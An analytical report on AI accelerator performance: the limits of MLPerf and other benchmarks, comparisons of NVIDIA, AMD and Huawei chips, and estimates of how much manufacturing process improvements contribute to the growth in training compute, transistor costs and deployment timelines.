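The chip's higher rating explains about half of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. The 4-bit format contributed surprisingly little. It doubles the MI355X's rated speed, but the format and seven months of software work together made the run only 1.23 times as fast, partly because AMD had to finish the run in FP8. On Llama 3.1 8B, which AMD trained entirely in 4 bits, the improvement was smaller, at 13%.

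### What MLPerf leaves out

MLPerf runs are very short. The shortest entry in the June round, on 512 GPUs, took 24 seconds. At the speed NVIDIA reported for the GB300 in June, 1,024 GB300s would process about 3 billion tokens during the 8-minute DeepSeek-V3 test. DeepSeek trained the actual DeepSeek-V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, almost 5,000 times as many.

Tests this short rarely encounter hardware failures, which interrupted Meta's Llama 3 run about every three hours. They are also too short to show whether training in a given number format stays stable. The NVFP4 model that broke down in Agrusa and colleagues' experiments did so only after 300 billion tokens, a hundred times the length of the DeepSeek-V3 test.

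Sellers also tune their benchmark entries more than most customers could. When AMD's engineers rewrote one step of the FLUX.1 image generator, the normalization, the whole run became 28% faster. A customer with a different model would have to do similar work or wait for AMD to do it. Customers can reuse the tuning for the benchmark's models. AMD published instructions for repeating its runs, and its partners' results on the two language models came within 6% of its own.

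Companies that sell chips also help write the tests. AMD led the development of the Llama 3.1 8B benchmark, according to *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Training v5.1 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2025). Rivals can object to a test that favors one design, or they can choose not to enter it. In June, nobody submitted times from non-NVIDIA chips for four of the seven models, including the two largest. Mujtaba's charts contain no times for processors from Cerebras, Huawei or Tesla. In November, 80% of the entries in the closed division still ran on NVIDIA hardware. If a designer doesn't enter, buyers have only its chips' ratings and any other available tests to compare.

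### Other tests

A *microbenchmark* repeatedly times one basic operation, such as a large matrix multiplication. Researchers can run it without the chip designer's help, and it can reveal limits missing from data sheets. Microbenchmarks exposed the imprecise FP8 sums of the H800, a chip from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, and the slowdown of Blackwell B300s at their power limit, both described in the previous section. But a microbenchmark leaves out communication between GPUs, so it gives only an upper bound on training speed.

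In December 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis published results from five months of testing AMD's MI300X against NVIDIA's H100 and H200, using microbenchmarks and short training runs. The MI300X has a higher rated speed for BF16 matrix multiplication than either NVIDIA chip, but it was slower in the tests.

| Chip | Rated speed (trillion operations/s) | Measured speed | Share of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
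| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | about 620 | 47% |
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | about 720 | 73% |

On paper the MI300X was 32% faster, but in the test it was 14% slower. SemiAnalysis mainly blamed AMD's software, which needed help from AMD's engineers before it ran well. By June 2026, AMD's next generation came within 6% of the B200 in MLPerf, so the weakness was not permanent. But AMD tuned those runs itself and chose which two models to enter, whereas SemiAnalysis had tried to test what an ordinary customer would get.

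An independent tester can also show how much the system around a chip matters. KRAI, a British benchmarking company, ran the LoRA test on two NVIDIA products from the Hopper generation, the GH200 in the British research computer Isambard AI and the H200 in HPE servers. With equal numbers of GPUs, the GH200 system took 30–35% longer. KRAI measured about 510 watts per GPU on the GH200 and 700 on the H200, and attributes most of the extra time to that difference in power.

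Customers' published training runs are the most realistic evidence. Meta's 41% utilization on Llama 3 and DeepSeek's 39% on V3 come from runs that lasted weeks, on models the companies meant to use, and neither company was selling the chips. But each run has its own model, cluster and software, so comparing two runs cannot establish which chip is better. The reports also arrive too late for a buyer choosing a chip at launch, who will have MLPerf results at best. NVIDIA introduced the H100 in 2022, and Meta published its account of training Llama 3 on it in 2024.

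### Reading a new chip's claim

For a claim about training speed, the following order of checks removes the largest distortions first.

1. Find the dense rating in the number format the training run will use. For 8-bit training on Rubin, that is 17,500 trillion operations per second, about a third of the advertised 50,000 trillion.
2. Divide it by the old chip's dense rating in the same format, counting whole packages on both sides. If one figure describes a rack or a data center, divide by the number of packages first.
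3. Compare power limits, memory bandwidth and link speeds. If these rose less than the peak rate, expect training to speed up by less as well. Save a dated copy of the specifications, since the seller may edit them.
4. Check whether the seller measured the result or projected it. For a measurement, look up the model, the number of chips and the age of the software on both sides.
5. Look for closed-division MLPerf times with equal numbers of chips, and calculate the ratio from the minutes. Use the best published time for the old chip, even if another company submitted it.
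6. For a run of several weeks, allow for failures and for software that nobody has tuned to the model. Replace the estimate when a customer publishes a full run.

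## How much of the growth in training compute comes from the process

A new AI processor usually combines a new process, new circuits and a new package, so it is hard to tell how much the process contributed. NVIDIA's last three generations make this easier. Between Hopper, the H100's generation, and Blackwell, NVIDIA redesigned the chip but kept nearly the same process. Between Blackwell and Rubin, it moved to a 3-nanometer process but kept two compute dies in each package.

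| | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| TSMC process | 4N | 4NP | 3 nm |
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Transistors (billions) | 80 | 208 | 336 |
| Dense BF16 (trillion operations/s) | 989 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Dense FP8 (trillion operations/s) | 1,979 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| Dense NVFP4 (trillion operations/s) | — | 10,000 | 35,000 |
| BF16 operations per second per transistor | 12,400 | 12,000 | 11,900 |

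### Hopper to Blackwell: nearly the same process

A GB200 GPU is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in BF16. It has two dies instead of one, so each die is only 1.26 times as fast. Moving from FP8 on an H100 to NVFP4 on a GB200 gives 5 times the speed, because the shorter numbers add another factor of 2. NVIDIA therefore gained far more from extra silicon and shorter numbers than from improving each die.

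The process did change a little. NVIDIA's 4N and 4NP both belong to TSMC's N5 family, which TSMC kept refining. Patel and Ahmad (2022) report in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* that N4 made circuits 6% smaller than N5 and that N4P, a later version, cut power by 22%. NVIDIA uses its own variants, so these figures are only a guide.

That refinement matters most for energy. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a figure of up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt for the H100. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the B200, the standard version of Blackwell, does about three times as much per watt as the A100. The A100 does 312 trillion operations per second at 400 watts, or 0.78 trillion per watt, so the B200 does about 2.3 trillion per watt, 1.7 times the H100's figure. If 4NP had the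 same 22% advantage over 4N that N4P has over N5, it would allow 1.28 times as many operations per joule, about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The real contribution is probably smaller, since 4N was already a refinement of N5.

### Blackwell to Rubin: a new process

Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as the GB200 and is 1.6 times as fast in BF16. It is about 1.8 times as fast as the B200, which is rated slightly below the GB200. In all three generations, NVIDIA's chips have performed about 12,000 BF16 operations per second per transistor.

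Extra transistors can therefore explain the whole BF16 gain, but they may not all come from the newer process. By TSMC's figures, N3E makes a typical chip only 1.3 times as dense as N5. The remaining factor of 1.24 must come from something else, such as denser cells or the separate input/output chiplets.

Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 in NVFP4. Transistors account for a factor of 1.6, and NVIDIA's decision to devote more of the chip to short number formats accounts for the remaining factor of 2.2.

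Energy efficiency in BF16 has hardly changed. At its 2,300-watt limit, Rubin's rating works out to 1.7 trillion operations per second per watt. If it kept its full rating at the 1,800-watt setting, the figure would be 2.2 trillion, slightly below the B200's 2.3 trillion. By the same calculation, Rubin is 1.6 to 2.1 times as efficient as the B200 in NVFP4. These figures are ratings divided by power limits, not measurements, and Rubin's faster memory uses some of the extra power.

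TSMC's promises suggest why a new process helped so little here. Patel and Ahmad report that TSMC initially expected N3 to need 27% less power than N5. N4P had already saved 22%, so moving from N4P to N3 would save only about 6%:

0.73 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 0.94

Later versions of N3 are somewhat better, but Blackwell's process already had much of the energy saving that N3 offered over the original N5.

### Huawei: an older process and more chips

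Huawei is an example of a designer that has to stay on an older process. US export controls cut the company off from TSMC, but it obtained, through another firm, Sophgo, about 2.9 million dies made on TSMC's 7-nanometer process. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that the vast majority of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C processors use those dies. Its totals imply two dies in each 910C.

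CloudMatrix 384 fills 16 racks and joins 384 of these processors through optical links, so that they work together like the GPUs in an NVIDIA rack.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 384 | 72 | 72 |
| Process | mostly TSMC 7 nm | TSMC 4NP | TSMC 3 nm |
| Dense BF16, whole system (10¹⁵ operations/s) | 300 | 180 | 288 |
| Dense BF16 per processor (10¹² operations/s) | 780 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
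| Dense BF16 per die (10¹² operations/s) | 390 | 1,250 | 2,000 |

Huawei's system is 1.7 times as fast as the GB200 rack because it has more than five times as many processors. Its dies are reasonably fast for a 7-nanometer process. The A100, a single die that TSMC also made on a 7-nanometer process, does 312 trillion BF16 operations per second, a fifth less than one of Huawei's dies.

The main drawback is energy use. Patel and colleagues estimate that CloudMatrix uses 4.1 times as much power as the GB200 rack, or 2.5 times as much per operation. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts the per-operation figure at 2.3.

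TSMC promised 30% less power from N7 to N5 and 22% less from N5 to N4P. Together these savings let a chip do 1 ÷ (0.70 × 0.78) ≈ 1.8 times as many operations per joule. The process could explain about two thirds of the 2.5-fold gap on a logarithmic scale. The other third would come from the chip's design, its older memory and the system's 6,912 optical transceivers. The process effect is larger here than in either of NVIDIA's transitions, partly because N7 and N4P are more than a full generation apart.

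The comparison also depends on the number format. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* reports that the GB200 rack is even faster in shorter formats. In the 4-bit format NVFP4, it is rated at 720 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, 2.4 times CloudMatrix's BF16 rating. A developer who had to train in 16 bits on CloudMatrix would use almost ten times as much energy per operation as one who trained in 4 bits on the GB200.

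Patel and colleagues argue that China has enough electricity but is short of silicon. An older process makes that shortage worse. Matching one GB200 in BF16 takes 3.2 Ascend 910Cs, which together contain more than six compute dies and about 26 memory stacks, compared with two dies and eight stacks in the GB200. Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which would match about 500,000 GB200s in BF16.

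Huawei has since built much larger installations than one CloudMatrix. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. That is equivalent to about 105,000 H100s, or 350 CloudMatrix systems. A single NVIDIA rack of 72 Rubin GPUs now nearly matches one CloudMatrix in BF16 performance.

### Yearly trends

Comparisons between individual chips can depend on one company's choices, so it helps to check them against longer trends. Epoch AI has estimated most of the relevant trends.

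| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed per chip | 1.36× | — |
| Speed per chip, with shorter formats counted | about 1.6× | since 2015 |
| Operations per joule | 1.3–1.4× | — |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× | since 2019 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | — |
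| Compute of frontier language models | 5× | since 2020 |

The 16-bit figure comes from Rahman (2024), *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. It agrees well with the growth across NVIDIA's three generations from the H100 to Rubin, where BF16 speed rose fourfold in four years, or by a factor of 1.42 a year.

The energy figure is a range because Epoch AI's numbers conflict. Its overview of AI chips gives growth of 40% a year but also a doubling time of 2.7 years, which works out to 29% a year. A threefold gain from the A100 in 2020 to the B200 in 2024 is 32% a year, closer to the lower number.

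Performance per dollar is the least useful of these trends for judging a process. Epoch AI found that it was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, which uses nearly the same process as the H100. By late 2025, the GB200 offered 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. The H100's own performance per dollar also rose with no change in the silicon, because its price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

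Epoch AI's measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the number format, which favors chips that are unusually fast in one format. On this measure, the GB300 offers 32% more per dollar than the GB200 because its rated speed in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, is 50% higher. At 8 bits, where the two chips are equally fast, the GB300 offers about 12% less per dollar.

### Dividing up the growth in training compute

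Growth in training compute is the product of growth in several factors, so their percentage gains cannot simply be added. Logarithms turn the product into a sum and give each factor a share:

**share = log(yearly growth of the factor) ÷ log(yearly growth of training compute)**

For faster chips, Rahman's 1.36 gives log 1.36 ÷ log 5 ≈ 19%.

Epoch AI measured the speed, number and running time of the chips in actual training runs. It fitted a separate trend to each.

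| Factor | Growth per year (10th–90th percentile) | Share of the three factors' growth | Share of fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41× (1.36–1.48) | 27% | 21% |
| More chips | 1.69× (1.50–1.91) | 41% | 33% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× (1.37–1.71) | 33% | 26% |
| Unexplained | — | — | 20% |

The middle column of shares matches the split that IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites from Epoch AI. The two columns differ because the three factors multiply to only 3.6-fold growth a year, while training compute in the same study grew 4.2-fold. Epoch AI attributes the difference to missing data, since it does not know all three factors for every model. The fivefold trend covers only frontier language models.

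Much of the unexplained fifth probably comes from larger clusters. When Epoch AI looked only at the five largest models at a time, the share from more chips rose to 48%. Better utilization may also have contributed. Among the 22 models with a utilization estimate, it rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, which would account for 7% of the three-factor total.

Faster chips therefore account for about a fifth of the growth, and the manufacturing process accounts for only part of that fifth. The estimates below show the process's yearly contribution.

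| Basis of the estimate | Growth per year | Share of fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Dally's process factor, 2.5× in ten years | 1.10× | 6% |
| Foundry promises for energy efficiency | 1.12–1.15× | 7–9% |
| One new process between the H100 and Rubin, 1.3–1.6× in four years | 1.07–1.13× | 4–7% |
| All gains in chip speed | 1.41× | 21% |

The first two rows measure energy and the third measures transistors, but all three fall between 4% and 9%. The last row is an upper limit, because it also includes the gains from every improvement in design.

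Fivefold annual growth multiplies training compute by 625 over four years. The move to 3 nanometers contributed at most a factor of 1.6, and without it compute would still have grown about 390-fold.

#### Indirect effects

If a more efficient process lets a data center power more chips, this breakdown counts the gain under "more chips".

A 100-megawatt data center could run about 73,000 H100s, based on the first section's multipliers for servers and cooling. Their combined BF16 rating is 7.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. NVIDIA's figure for 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which would use the same power, is 1.6 × 10²⁰, or 2.2 times as much, although this assumes that the GPUs run at full speed on reduced power. The 27% power saving that TSMC first promised for N3 would explain a factor of 1.37, or about 40% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The manufacturing process matters more to a developer with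 limited electricity than to one who can keep adding power.

Breaking the growth down by spending gives a similar result to breaking it down by chips. According to Epoch AI, training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Higher spending therefore accounts for 78% of the growth in training compute. The other 22% comes from more computing per dollar, and the process again accounts for only part of that.

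#### When runs stop getting longer

The share from chips will rise if the other factors grow more slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* considers runs of more than a year unlikely under current conditions. A developer whose runs last 90 days and lengthen 1.53-fold a year would reach that limit in a little over three years.

The computing power used for frontier training runs, not counting how long they last, grows about 2.4-fold a year, the product of Epoch AI's trends for faster chips (1.41-fold) and more chips (1.69-fold). If training compute grew only at that rate, faster chips would account for 39% of its growth, even though they would be improving no faster than before.

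### How firm the breakdown is

The share of growth in training compute that comes from faster chips depends on which operations we count. Epoch AI found that the raw number of operations per second rose only about 20% a year, and that tensor cores and shorter number formats provided the rest of the increase in chip speed. Faster chips account for 11% of the growth in compute at the 20% rate, and 29% at a rate of 1.6-fold a year, which counts shorter formats. The share also depends on the starting year, because Epoch AI's estimate of annual growth in the speed of chips used in training runs rises from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold if the data begin in 2017 instead of 2018.

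The amount of compute used for training is itself uncertain because most developers no longer publish it. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for its growth is 4 to 6 times a year. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train the company's models, IT之家 reported. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, many of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

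On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that that figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practices tasks and learns from its scores. The figure therefore cannot be low merely because Anthropic left out that stage. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic was describing only *most* models, so its largest could still have used more than 10²⁶.

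Errors of this kind have a modest effect on the breakdown. If estimates for the newest models were twice the true values, and estimates for models from six years earlier were correct, annual growth would be about 4.5-fold instead of fivefold, and the share from faster chips would rise from 21% to 23%. A tenfold error would raise it to 28%.

A slowdown in the largest runs would matter more. In mid-2026 the largest known training run was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 25 times the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so the largest known run has grown only 2.7-fold a year since then. At that rate, faster chips would account for about 35% of the growth. The calculation leaves out any larger runs that developers have kept secret.

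### What a transistor costs

For decades, each new process also made transistors much cheaper. Patel and Ahmad estimated in 2022 that an N3E wafer would cost about 35% more than an N5 wafer. With the densest cells, N3E fits 56% more logic into the same area, so each transistor costs

1.35 ÷ 1.56 ≈ 0.87

as much as before. They round this to a saving of 15% and call it the weakest for a major process in more than 50 years. For a typical chip, with a density gain of only 1.3 times, the cost per transistor is roughly flat or even slightly higher.

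Later price estimates are more favorable. Epoch AI uses median prices of $17,500 for a 5-nanometer wafer and $20,000 for a 3-nanometer wafer, which is 14% more. At those prices, transistors on the 3-nanometer process are 27% cheaper with the densest cells and 12% cheaper in a typical chip. The estimates may differ partly because Epoch AI's prices are for 2024 and 2025. But TSMC does not publish what its customers pay, and Epoch AI's ranges ($16,000–19,000 and $17,000–22,000) are wide enough to allow almost no saving for a typical chip. Designing a chip for a newer process also costs more, so customers need to buy more chips before they save any money.

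The wafer price matters little for an AI processor. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the cost of a Blackwell GPU.

| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Memory | $2,900 |
| Packaging | $1,100 |
| Processor dies | under 15% of the total |
| All parts, including packaging losses | $6,400 |

The cost of the processor dies follows from Epoch AI's inputs. About 65 dies of 800 square millimeters fit on a wafer, and at a yield of 60%, 39 work. If the wafer costs $17,000, each working die costs about $440, and the two in a B200 cost about $870, or 14% of the total.

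NVIDIA has more reason to choose a new process for speed than for cheaper transistors. If the wafer price rose by 35%, the B200 would cost only about $300, or 5%, more to make. That would easily be worth paying for a process that fits 1.6 times as many arithmetic units into the same package. A 15% saving per transistor would lower the cost of an unchanged chip by about 2%.

Logic is also a small part of the cost of other designers' chips. Epoch AI estimates that across NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon, logic stayed at 13–14% of component costs from early 2024 to late 2025, while memory rose from 52% to 63%. Logic is an even smaller share of the selling price. Epoch AI estimates NVIDIA's gross margin on a B200 at about 80%, and at that margin the processor dies make up about 3% of the price.

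### From first production to large clusters

A process reaches training runs years after the foundry starts volume production. The longest complete record is for the N5 family.

| Process | Volume production | AI processors | Largest spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 family | early 2020 | H100 in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 | H100 and H200 peaked in the third quarter of 2024, followed by Blackwell |
| N3 family | late 2022 (N3), late 2023 (N3E) | AMD MI355X in 2025, Rubin in 2026 | not yet known |
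| N2 | late 2025 | AMD MI450 family, planned for late 2026 | not yet known |

Epoch AI estimates that the GB200 and GB300 accounted for 79% of spending on the AI chips it tracks in the last quarter of 2025. Both are made on a version of TSMC's N5 process, which had entered volume production almost six years earlier. By the end of 2025, TSMC had also started making chips on N2, two generations ahead of N5.

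Manufacturing accounts for only a few months of this delay, and the longer delays come before and after it. Phone companies, whose dies are small, often use a new process first, and AI chip designers may wait until large dies yield well. A designer can move faster by putting small compute dies on the new process, as AMD plans to do with N2 after a delay of about a year.

After the first shipments, suppliers need time to produce enough packages and memory, and buyers need buildings and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, though construction can begin before the chips are ready. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expected that a rack NVIDIA had scheduled for 2027 would not reach most of its eventual numbers until 2029. If Rubin follows that pattern, most of its racks will be running in 2028, more than four years after N3E entered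 mass production.

Developers then keep using a chip for years. For NVIDIA's V100 and later designs, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The interval for individual designs ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years. Frontier training in any given year therefore uses chips made with a mix of processes, and a new process raises their average speed only gradually.

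TSMC plans to start mass production of A14 in the second half of 2028. If AMD or another designer adopts it as quickly as AMD plans to adopt N2, the first AI processors on A14 could ship in 2029. If the time from mass production to the largest effect on training is as long for A14 as the time from N5's mass production to the peak of H100 spending, about four and a half years, that effect will come in 2033.
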